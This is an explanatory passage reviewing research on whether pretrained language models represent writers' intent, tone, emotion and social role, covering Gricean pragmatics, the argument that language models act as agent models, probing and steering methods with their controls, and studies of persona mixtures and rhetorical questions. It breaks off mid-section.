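# What language models learn about speaker intent and emotional tone from pretraining text

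## Intent, tone, emotion, style and role defined

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word comes next in a text. Developers train it by having it make this guess repeatedly on a very large collection of writing, including novels, manuals, forum arguments and court records. Most of that text was written by people who had a purpose, a mood and a position relative to their readers, but seldom stated them. Researchers want to know how much a model learns about these anyway. It may form internal representations of what writers want and feel, or it may only learn which words, punctuation and formats tend to go together. Telling these possibilities apart requires defining intent, tone, emotion and role more precisely than people do in everyday conversation.

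In an example from a dataset that Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built for *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, two colleagues leave work at the same time on a Friday. One asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other answers, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Literally, the answer is a question about the speaker's own habits, and it contains neither "yes" nor "gym". The speaker still conveys that the answer is yes and that the gym is a Friday routine. This is the implicature, the content that a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener works out from context. The tone is playful, with a little sarcasm. The speaker probably intends to answer the question and keep things friendly. The reply also relies on a social relation in which colleagues can tease each other, so a new recruit would be unlikely to say it to the managing director.

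These features can vary independently. "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" gives the same yes to the same colleague, but candidly and without the joke. The other features can also change while the wording stays the same. If a tired bookkeeper's spouse asks, "Are you doing the invoices?" and the bookkeeper replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", the same words are now a complaint.

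### What speakers mean and what they do

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what it is for a person, rather than a sentence, to mean something. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. He distinguished this from the meaning of natural signs. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken, because the bell's meaning depends on somebody's intention. To show why the audience must recognise the intention, Grice compared a photograph with a drawing. If I show a man a photograph of a neighbour being over-familiar with his wife, it will persuade him whatever he thinks my intentions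 are, but if I draw the scene, he will believe it only if he takes me to be telling him something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at night. You conclude that your own lights are off because you see that she wants you to think so.

Grice distinguishes a spontaneous frown, which is a natural sign of displeasure, from a deliberate one, which works only if the onlooker takes it as meant to convey displeasure. Writers can likewise reveal anger unintentionally, in clipped sentences, or express it deliberately.

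Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, also explained how listeners recover an implicature. A man is asked how a friend is getting on at his job in a bank, and replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener presumes that the speaker is cooperating, which means saying enough, being truthful, keeping to the point and being clear. The remark about prison seems irrelevant unless the speaker thinks the friend is the sort of person who might steal, so that is what he implicates. Unlike literal content, this kind of implicature can be cancelled without contradiction ("not that I think he would ever take anything"). The gym reply works similarly. The dataset's notes class it as an open breach of truthfulness, though it could also be called a breach of relevance, since a question about one's habits is not, on its face, an answer.

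Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* distinguishes three acts a person performs in speaking. When someone shouts "It is going to charge," the locutionary act is uttering words with that sense and reference. The illocutionary act, or speech act, is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or merely remarking. A listener may understand the words perfectly and still not know which of these the speaker is doing. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as frightening the listener. As a rough test for telling the last two apart, one can say "I warn you that" but not "I alarm you that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference between content and force with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share a content but differ in what the speaker does with it. Searle's *A Taxonomy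 of Illocutionary Acts* sorts speech acts by their point. Representatives commit the speaker to the truth of something, directives try to get the listener to act, and commissives commit the speaker to a future action. Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, express a psychological state, and declarations, such as "You're fired", make something so by saying it.

Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to convey or bring about by saying something. It is broader than Grice's speaker meaning. For example, a woman might tell her brother that the bridge is closed, hoping he will stay for dinner. In Grice's sense, she means only that the bridge is closed, but her intent also includes getting him to stay. A model would predict her next sentence better if it took that intent into account.

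### Sentiment, tone and emotion

Emotion fits poorly into the scheme of speech acts. Austin noticed that people show emotion when they swear, but there is no formula like "I warn you" for doing so. People can also express a state they are not in. Searle pointed out that a person who apologises expresses regret even if the apology is insincere. Text is therefore more direct evidence of the state a writer expresses than of the state the writer is in.

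Computing researchers use words for feeling loosely. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, group emotion, sentiment, personality, mood and attitudes under "affective" meaning, and *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) uses "sentiment analysis" as an umbrella term that includes emotions. So a paper that reports a "sentiment" feature in a model may have found any of several things. The psychologist Klaus Scherer's typology, described in *Computing with Affective Lexicons* (2017), makes finer distinctions. An emotion is a fairly brief response to an event that matters to the person, such as anger, shame or joy. A mood is weaker, more diffuse and longer, and often has no apparent cause. An attitude is a lasting like or dislike of something. The typology puts words such as "distant", "cold" and "warm" in a separate group, which is close to what most people call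 tone.

Sentiment is whether an attitude is positive or negative, and tone is how someone expresses an attitude or other content. "The soup fell somewhat short of our expectations" and "Ugh, that soup was grim" agree in sentiment but differ in tone. Emotion is more specific than sentiment. "I'm furious that they cancelled the concert" and "I'm heartbroken that they cancelled the concert" are both negative, but one speaker is angry and the other is sad. Psychologists order emotions mainly by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how intense they are. Fury and heartbreak are similar in valence but can differ greatly in arousal. The same tone can also accompany different emotions. "I write to inform you that my father died on Tuesday" and "I write to inform you that my father came home on Tuesday" are equally stiff and formal, but a reader would guess that the feelings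 behind them are very different.

### Style and genre, persona and role

Style is the set of choices in wording, sentence shape and punctuation that runs through a piece of writing. Genre is the kind of text it is, such as a recipe, obituary or product review, each with its own purpose and conventions. "Beat the eggs, then add the flour" and "Give the eggs a good whack, then in goes the flour" are both recipe instructions, but their styles differ. "Turn left, then cross the bridge" has the same style as the first instruction but belongs to a different genre. Genre predicts feeling so well that a program that recognised the layout of a complaint letter could predict "unacceptable" and "refund" without detecting that anybody was annoyed.

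The last two terms, persona and social role, describe the speaker. A persona is the set of traits, values and manner that stay the same across what one speaker says. A social role is the speaker's position relative to the listener or in a group, such as teacher, customer or specialist. Two people in the same role can have different personas. One nurse may say, "Let's change that dressing, and then you can tell me about the grandchildren," while another says, "Dressing. Hold still." One persona can also appear in several roles. A joker might say "Essays by Friday or I start singing" as a teacher and "My refund by Friday or I start singing" as a customer.

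Role also changes what an utterance does. In Searle's example, a general who asks a private to clean up the room has probably given an order, while a private who asks the same of a general has made a suggestion or a request. Such effects are part of pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists power, culture and the protection of people's self-esteem among the social factors involved. A listener who understands every word may therefore still misjudge the intent if they don't know who outranks whom.

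### How a model is made and how researchers look inside it

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have been more likely. Training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). Developers trained the OLMo-2 models, which Yu and colleagues tested, on up to 6 trillion tokens.

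A language model has layers, often several dozen, between its input and its prediction. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, and the next layer revises that list based on the preceding tokens. This list is called the hidden state, or activation. It depends on context as well as on the word, so "Friday" can have one hidden state in the gym exchange and another in the quarrel over invoices. Researchers would look in the hidden states for any record the model might keep of the difference between a joke and a complaint.

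A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference optimization then shifts the model toward outputs that people prefer, and further reinforcement learning often follows. An assistant that handles tone well might have learned to do so in either pretraining or post-training, so evidence about pretraining has to come from base models or from comparisons with them.

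Researchers often treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property, such as positive sentiment, increases. One simple way to find a candidate direction for sentiment is to subtract the average hidden state for many hostile reviews from the average for many favourable ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the direction were **v** = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state **h** = (2, 1) would then have a score of **v**·**h** = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the direction tracks sentiment well, a text with a higher score would be more favourable.

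A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a weighted sum, plus a cut-off, from examples that people have labelled. If it classifies new texts well, a simple formula can recover the property from the hidden states. Probes still need controls, because they may be detecting wording that accompanies the property instead. In steering, researchers intervene by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's hidden states as it writes, then check whether the text changes as predicted. In the small example, adding 3**v** moves **h** from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4) and raises its score from 2 to 5. If the model then writes more favourably, its output depends on that direction. However, if steering makes words such as "lovely" and "delicious" more frequent, it may have changed only the vocabulary and not the attitude expressed.

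### The question

Pretraining text comes without labels for intent or mood. A novelist may write "he said bitterly", but in training those words are just more tokens to predict, and most bitter remarks have no such tag. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, observe that people rarely write down the reasoning that leads a listener to an implied meaning. In their examples, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter playing a video game, but it amounts to a confession of unfinished homework when a panicked student asks classmates.

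A base model trained only on text has inferred whatever it knows about that difference from words, as a human reader of old letters must. A surface cue is a feature of wording, punctuation, style or genre that accompanies a property without being it, as exclamation marks accompany excitement. How general the model's learning is remains an open question, because pretraining may give it hidden states that track intent, tone, emotion and role themselves, or only their surface cues.

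If a model represents scolding, its hidden states should separate the father's question from the student's, even though the wording is identical. They should also group the father's question with "That game can wait, young lady", which shares almost no words with it, and altering those states should change what the model writes next. The first of these is harder to establish than it sounds, because Arai and Ren's description of the scene contains the word "sternly", and a model could separate the two cases using that word alone.

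Representing an emotion is also different from having one. A reader can recognize anger in a letter without feeling angry. A direction for anger in a model's hidden states would show that the model detects anger in text, and perhaps that it uses this to predict what comes next. Experiments of this kind do not test whether the model feels anything.

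## Why predicting text might require modelling its author

What people write next depends on what they believe and want, so a language model would predict their words better if it could infer something about them. This is a reason to expect models to learn more than surface cues. Andreas (2022) develops this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*.

Andreas's argument starts with a model of how people produce text. A writer drawn from the population has beliefs *B* and desires *D* with probability *p*(*B*, *D*), forms a communicative intention *I* with probability *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*), and produces an utterance *U* with probability *p*(*U* | *I*). The training text contains only the utterances. Andreas acknowledges that this is a simplification, since writers' states also include emotions, and some web text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it.

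These hidden causes make a document consistent. The web contradicts itself on almost any subject, but a single page mostly doesn't, because one person wrote it with one set of views and one purpose. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anybody believes this, so knowing what most people think about rutabagas is little help in predicting the next words. A model would have to predict what else someone who does believe it is likely to believe.

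A good predictor should therefore infer the author's state from the text so far and use it. In symbols, with *z* standing for a possible author state:

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(next | z, context) × p(z | context)

The prediction is an average of what each possible author would write next, weighted by how likely that author is given the text so far. On this basis, Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. A model starts with a wide range of possible authors, and each new word, including any it generates itself, narrows that range.

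### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas built a small artificial world to show that this can happen. Its encyclopedia contains propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, and the three types are equally common. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train a small LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The articles were not labelled with their author's type.

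An ideal predictor's probabilities are easy to calculate if the two sets are equally large and share no propositions, and authors draw each proposition independently. The first proposition in an article has a 1/2 chance of coming from set A. Once an A proposition has appeared, the author can't be B-type. An A-type author was certain to write one, while an O-type author had an even chance, so the author is twice as likely to be A-type as O-type. The chance that the next proposition also comes from set A is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five A propositions in a row, the odds in favour of an A-type author are 32 to 1 and the chance of another A proposition is 65/66.

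In this world, tracking the author would roughly halve a predictor's uncertainty about which set each proposition comes from. A predictor that ignored authorship would have one bit of uncertainty per proposition, or ten bits per article, while one that followed the formula would have about 4.9 bits per article.

The trained network behaved much like the ideal one. When Andreas sampled articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, compared with very nearly a third of each in an ideal sample. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles.

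No probe could do much better, because some O-type authors are impossible to identify from only five propositions. An O-type author has a 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 chance of writing all five from a single set, and the best guess about that author will then be wrong. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the highest possible accuracy is 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or about 98%. The probe came close to this limit, so the network's hidden state contained practically everything the text revealed about its author.

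To test whether the network used this information, Andreas started it from the average hidden state for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type output 89% of the time and O-type output the rest of the time.

The toy experiment is limited in what it can show about tone or intent because an author's type is only the set of propositions the author draws from. The calculation of the best possible accuracy used only which set each proposition belonged to, so a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur, could also reach 98%. The network discovered unlabelled groups of authors and used them to predict, but the experiment can't distinguish a model of the author from a tally of vocabulary, since both would give the same results.

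For evidence about real models, Andreas relied on other people's experiments. One found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained on product reviews. In another, Li and colleagues used linear probes to recover the state of objects in text adventures and laboratory protocols, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief. But in a straightforward protocol, the writer's beliefs about the beaker are true, so the model could be representing either the beaker's actual state or the writer's belief about it.

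His evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model may have inferred the kind of author from the prompt, or it may have responded to the genre, since text that mentions professors tends to contain different sentences from text about cover-ups.

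Andreas also describes a failure in which a model wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then that her mother always made it for her as a child, a contradiction nobody with coherent memories would write. The sample came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so neither this failure nor his successes with the same model can be confidently attributed to pretraining alone.

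### The objection that text is only form

Two years earlier, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had denied that such learning was possible. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that understanding language requires connecting words to something outside them, including what speakers intend to communicate. Training text contains only the words, or "form", so learning to predict it "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They illustrated this with a deep-sea octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) frames the question as whether the octopus could learn to take one speaker's place without any exposure to life on land. The octopus might well learn which replies usually follow which remarks, but if a speaker described a danger that had never come up before, it would have only earlier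 sentences to draw on.

This objection applies to the step where the model infers the author's state. If intentions never appear in the data, it is hard to see how a model could learn them. The encyclopedia example partly answers this, because the network never saw an author's type either, yet recovered it from the pattern that type left in the text. But the network learned only which articles belong together, not what it is to believe that cats are mammals. A model might likewise group angry letters together and predict what angry people write next, with no access to anger beyond the letters. That would fall well short of understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, but it would involve more than counting surface features such as exclamation marks.

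Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) give a more formal reply in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They too treat the writer's state, here a set of beliefs about the world, as a hidden variable that the model has to average over. The text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago" is much more probable if the writer is a legendary Viking hero than if the writer is a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. They then ask whether an ideal model's probabilities reveal entailment, where one sentence can't be true unless another is too.

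In the simplest case that Merrill and colleagues consider, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Sentence *x* then entails sentence *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), meaning that a speaker who has said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*. For example, everyone who believes that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one, so a speaker who has said the first can always say either one next. If *x* does not entail *y*, some speakers believe *x* but not *y*, so *xy* is rarer than *xx*. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for speakers who try to be both informative and brief, as in Grice's account of conversation. We can therefore learn facts about meaning from the statistics of text, provided that we know something about why people speak.

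The proof assumes a perfect model. Running the test by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences for pairs of four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for pairs of ten-word sentences. The second figure is roughly ten million times the size of GPT-3's training data.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. It detected entailment well above chance, and on broad collections of sentences it worked better with models that were better at predicting text, but the result was the reverse of what the theory predicts. By the theory, people should rarely say "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence adds nothing, yet the models usually gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others. The researchers then checked actual writing and found that between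 0.24% of sentences (in Wikipedia) and 1.88% (in a collection of news) followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the theory predicts fewer than one in ten thousand. People repeat themselves, partly to explain. The models had learned something about how meanings relate, but the theory was wrong about what writers are trying to do, and any argument that infers what models know from what authors aim to do could go wrong in the same way.

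Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took the objection further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that the text it generates is not grounded in communicative intent, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, the text seems coherent because readers tend to find intentions in whatever they read.

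A model could lack communicative intent and still represent other people's. Andreas agrees that his encyclopedia network has no intent as a whole, since its beliefs change from one article to the next, but he thinks it can represent the intent of the author it is imitating. Bender and colleagues' account of human reading gives his view some support. They observe that when we read something by a stranger, we build a partial model of the writer and use it to interpret the words, though we draw on a lifetime of dealing with people and a language model has only other texts. Their warning about readers still applies. A reader may be supplying most of the fury in a furious paragraph from a language model, so the paragraph tells us little about whether the model represents fury.

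### What writers leave out

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could answer questions about what people think and feel, leaving aside whether models understand anything. GPT-3 got 55% right on three-choice questions about everyday social situations, more than 30 points below human performance. It got 60% on two-choice questions about where a character thinks an object is, but 90–100% when asked where the object actually was. GPT-3 and these scores are long out of date, but the researchers' explanation for the scores has dated less because it concerns the text that models learn from.

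Most training text is "static", meaning that people wrote it to be fairly self-contained and for a general audience. Writers of such text leave out what their readers already know, as well as their reasons for choosing some words over others. For example, someone who asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S." concludes that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say, because a more specific answer would have been more helpful. Static text also seldom includes the audience's reaction.

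Sap and colleagues add that stories mostly follow one protagonist, so secondary characters' feelings get less attention. GPT-3 did worse on questions about those characters. In one example, Aubrey was babysitting Tracey's children to earn extra money. When asked what Tracey would want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is more likely to be Aubrey's plan.

Training raises the probability of the word a writer used, which lowers the probability of the words the writer could have used instead. Over many conversations, a model could learn that people who know where a friend lives usually name a town, and that vague answers often lead to "Why won't you tell me?" The data contain this contrast without the reason for it. Forum threads also record how other people took a remark, but the record is incomplete because, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human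 Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes, most dialogue in training data is short or consists of messages written at different times, and records of people over months or years are rare.

The problem of unstated reasons is harder to resolve. Andreas acknowledges that programs that have to discover hidden variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones. He suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with the author's beliefs and goals might help, because a few dozen annotated examples greatly improved programs that learn grammar.

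### Whether models take the cheaper route

Even if inferring the author would improve prediction, a model may predict just as well by another method. The mixture formula is a rule of probability that holds for any predictor and any way of dividing authors into types, so it can't show which method a model uses.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, asked what a perfect predictor's hidden state would have to contain. Their answer is a predictive sufficient statistic, which is a summary *s* of the text so far that predicts the next item as well as the full text does:

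p(next | text so far) = p(next | s)

If each text comes from one of several possible sources, the probabilities of those sources given the text are such a summary. The encyclopedia is an example with three sources.

They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences and used probes to look for the expected summaries. In one experiment, the sequences were numbers drawn from bell curves with different centres and spreads. Linear probes could read both from the hidden states. The spread is the more interesting result, since the centre alone is enough for the best single guess at the next number. The networks hadn't simply stored the sequence. From the hidden state at the tenth number, a probe recovered that number exactly but gave only noisy estimates of the other nine.

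This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce compact summaries of hidden causes, but the data had only a few causes, and the researchers knew what they were. A writer's mood is one of very many influences on a real text, and a useful summary may keep only the part of that mood that affects the next few words.

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes directly. They gave transformers example pairs (*x*, *y*) that followed a hidden rule and had them predict *y* for a new *x*. If the rule multiplies *x* by some hidden weights, a network can work out the weights and apply them, or it can average the answers for examples that resemble the new *x*. One version of the network had a narrow bottleneck that forced it to summarise the examples before it saw the new *x*, while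 the standard version had no such restriction.

The bottleneck version learned to extract the hidden variable, but it predicted no better than the standard version, which was slightly more accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the bottleneck had no general advantage because the later part of the network made poor use of what the earlier part had found. When Mittal and colleagues supplied the correct formula for that later part, performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly.

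These networks predicted single answers rather than running text, so the comparison with language models is an analogy. It still weakens the argument that a language model must be modelling the author if it predicts text well. A network can predict well without being made to infer the hidden cause, and it can represent the hidden cause without using it properly, so Andreas's two claims need separate tests.

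For most complaint letters, a model that reacts only to stock phrases will predict the next sentence about as well as one that infers the writer's annoyance. It will do worse only on unusual letters, such as an icily polite one. The more of these letters the training text contains, the more training rewards a model for inferring the writer's emotion.

### Pretrained models as mixtures of personas

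Kang and colleagues applied the mixture formula to current base models. They call a pretrained model a persona mixture model because it averages over the people who might be speaking, each in a particular state of emotion, belief and purpose. A short context could have come from many people, so the model's continuations should vary widely. A longer sample of one person's conversation should narrow them. They describe post-training as pushing the model toward a single assistant's voice whatever the context.

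The study compared seven open models before and after post-training by having each write the human side of real conversations. The base models gave human replies about the same probability per token as their own output, while the post-trained versions gave human replies a much lower probability. The study also compared the models' replies with human ones using MAUVE, a score that equals 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit threads and two collections of people's chats with AI systems, and post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

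One example comes from a travel-planning task in which the simulated traveller has ten private preferences and the assistant opens by asking how they are doing today. The real person said they were fine, and so did the base model. The post-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Post-trained models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9–1.2 for base models. Post-trained models also tended to repeat the wording of their preferences, which made the preferences easier to spot when counting and explains part of the gap.

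The evidence about intent is weaker. Kang and colleagues labelled each turn in task-oriented conversations by its function, such as giving information, and compared the order of these functions in human and simulated dialogue. For three-turn sequences, the base version of one Mistral model scored 0.330 and the post-trained version scored 0.346, where 0 means identical to the human pattern. For a Qwen2.5 model, the post-trained version was slightly closer to the human pattern.

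These measurements all concern what the models write. They fit the idea of a mixture of speakers, but a model that relied on surface cues would produce the same spread of replies if it predicted equally well. Kang and colleagues follow Andreas on whether the hidden states represent the speaker's state, and do not test the question themselves.

### Where the argument leaves the question

If Andreas is right, a base model's hidden states should contain information about a writer's state wherever that information improves prediction, and altering it should change the text the model produces next. The information should also become more precise as a text goes on. Researchers can test all three predictions, and a model that met none of them would be strong evidence against his claim.

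The argument gives no reason to expect a model to represent a state of mind that never affects the text. Telling sincere apologies from insincere ones helps a model predict text only if the two differ in wording or in what follows, for example if insincere apologisers tend to blame the other person two paragraphs later. Even then, a model might be tracking insincerity, or it might only have learned what usually follows "I'm sorry if anyone was offended".

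## How to tell a representation from a surface cue

Suppose researchers claim that a model represents irony. They might mean only that a classifier can sort ironic remarks from sincere ones using the model's hidden states. They might also mean that the model works out that a speaker doesn't mean what she says, and uses this to predict what she will do next. The more ambitious claim should pass five tests, roughly in rising order of strength:

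1. A probe can read the property from the hidden states of new texts.
2. The wording alone doesn't give the answer away.
3. The probe still works on new phrasings, topics and datasets.
4. Changing the hidden state changes the model's behaviour as predicted.
5. The representation attaches to the right speaker.

### Reading the property from hidden states

To build a probe for irony, researchers collect remarks that people have labelled ironic or sincere, run each one through the model, and save the hidden state at one layer, usually for the last token. The difference-of-means probe subtracts the average for sincere remarks from the average for ironic ones, **w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, and scores a new remark as **w**·**h**. A logistic probe instead searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. It converts the score into a probability,

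p(ironic | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

and training adjusts **w** and the cut-off b to make the correct labels *y* probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version, which minimises

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | **h**ᵢ) + α‖**w**‖²

where the last term penalises large weights. The two methods can disagree. As Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates, two groups can overlap heavily along the line between their averages and still be easy to separate along another direction.

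Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ironic remark higher than a randomly chosen sincere one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe with far more inputs than training examples can fit those examples perfectly whatever their labels, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence of a representation. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 100 equations with 8,193 unknowns, which is possible for practically any labels, including coin flips. The study therefore measured accuracy only on examples outside the probe's training set, and chose the penalty without using those examples. It also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure how well it scores when the labels are meaningless.

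Shuffled labels also show how much trying many layers and reporting the best can inflate a score. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, but picking the best layer gave up to 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71–0.77, so the result holds, but 0.62 could easily have been mistaken for a modest real effect. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including surface cues, so this test rules out luck and overfitting, but a probe that relies on exclamation marks would still pass. The study therefore goes too far in concluding that its probe detects whether an answer is correct and not some spurious structure.

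Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related worry, that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. They probed for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Since the network could memorise even random tags well, its accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

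*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are nothing like language and reward memorising. "Love", for example, gets a single tag whether it is a noun or a verb. For intent and emotion, a more important limit is that high selectivity may not rule out a surface cue. An anger probe that responded only to insults could be highly selective, because a model may well give insults similar hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

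### Ruling out the wording

Researchers test a bag-of-words baseline on the same new texts as the probe to measure how well vocabulary alone predicts intent or tone. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. If the probe does better, it may still be using word order or layout.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a probe that identified which of three types of reasoning a question called for with 100% accuracy on new questions. But each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark. When they removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the separation between types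 came entirely from format. However, because each benchmark corresponded to one type of reasoning, this step would also have removed a genuine representation of reasoning type. Neither result therefore shows whether the hidden states represented the type of reasoning or only the format.

A better approach is to compare texts that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284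 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. An emotion researcher could likewise shuffle labels within each genre. A probe that only recognised complaint letters would then do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

Surface-matched pairs are stricter still. They are identical where researchers measure the hidden state and differ only in what came before. For example:

"Rosa hates rain and loves sun. It rained all through her holiday. 'Lovely weather,' she said."

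Swapping "hates" and "loves" makes Rosa's remark sincere without changing which words the text contains, so a bag-of-words classifier can only guess. A classifier that uses the phrase "hates rain" would do better, but researchers can defeat it by adding versions in which the holiday was sunny, because the Rosa who hates rain is then sincere. With those versions included, no word or short phrase predicts irony, so a probe that detects it at the end of the remark must be relying on something the model computed by combining Rosa's tastes with the weather. The probe might still be detecting that somebody's wishes were disappointed, rather than irony itself. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) applies a looser form of matching to emotion, using scenes that evoke a feeling without naming it.

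### Two probes for rhetorical questions

A probe can transfer from one dataset to another without showing that the model has a general representation, as Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in one case in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. Researchers often take transfer as evidence of a general representation because a probe that has learned a quirk of one dataset should fail on another.

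People ask rhetorical questions, such as "Do you really believe that?", to make a point rather than to get information. Yao and colleagues used two collections of questions that people had labelled rhetorical or informational. One contains 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the preceding tweet, and 2,332 of them are rhetorical. The other contains 971 questions from Reddit, each with the paragraph it appeared in, and 609 are rhetorical. The main models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, had both gone through post-training, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about pretraining.

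The researchers took the hidden state of the last token and kept the 64 dimensions along which the texts varied most, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Probes trained and tested on the same collection reached an AUROC of about 0.85–0.9 on Twitter and 0.8–0.85 on Reddit. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, they still reached about 0.7–0.8.

Yao and colleagues then checked whether the probes ranked the same questions as most rhetorical. They ranked one set of questions with both a Twitter-trained probe and a Reddit-trained probe, took the top fifth of each ranking, and divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was often below 0.2. For the 484 Reddit test questions, each list has about 97 entries, so an overlap of 0.2 means about 32 shared questions, compared with about 19 for two random lists. The overlap was somewhat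 higher for the least rhetorical questions, at 0.3–0.4. The probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2–0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

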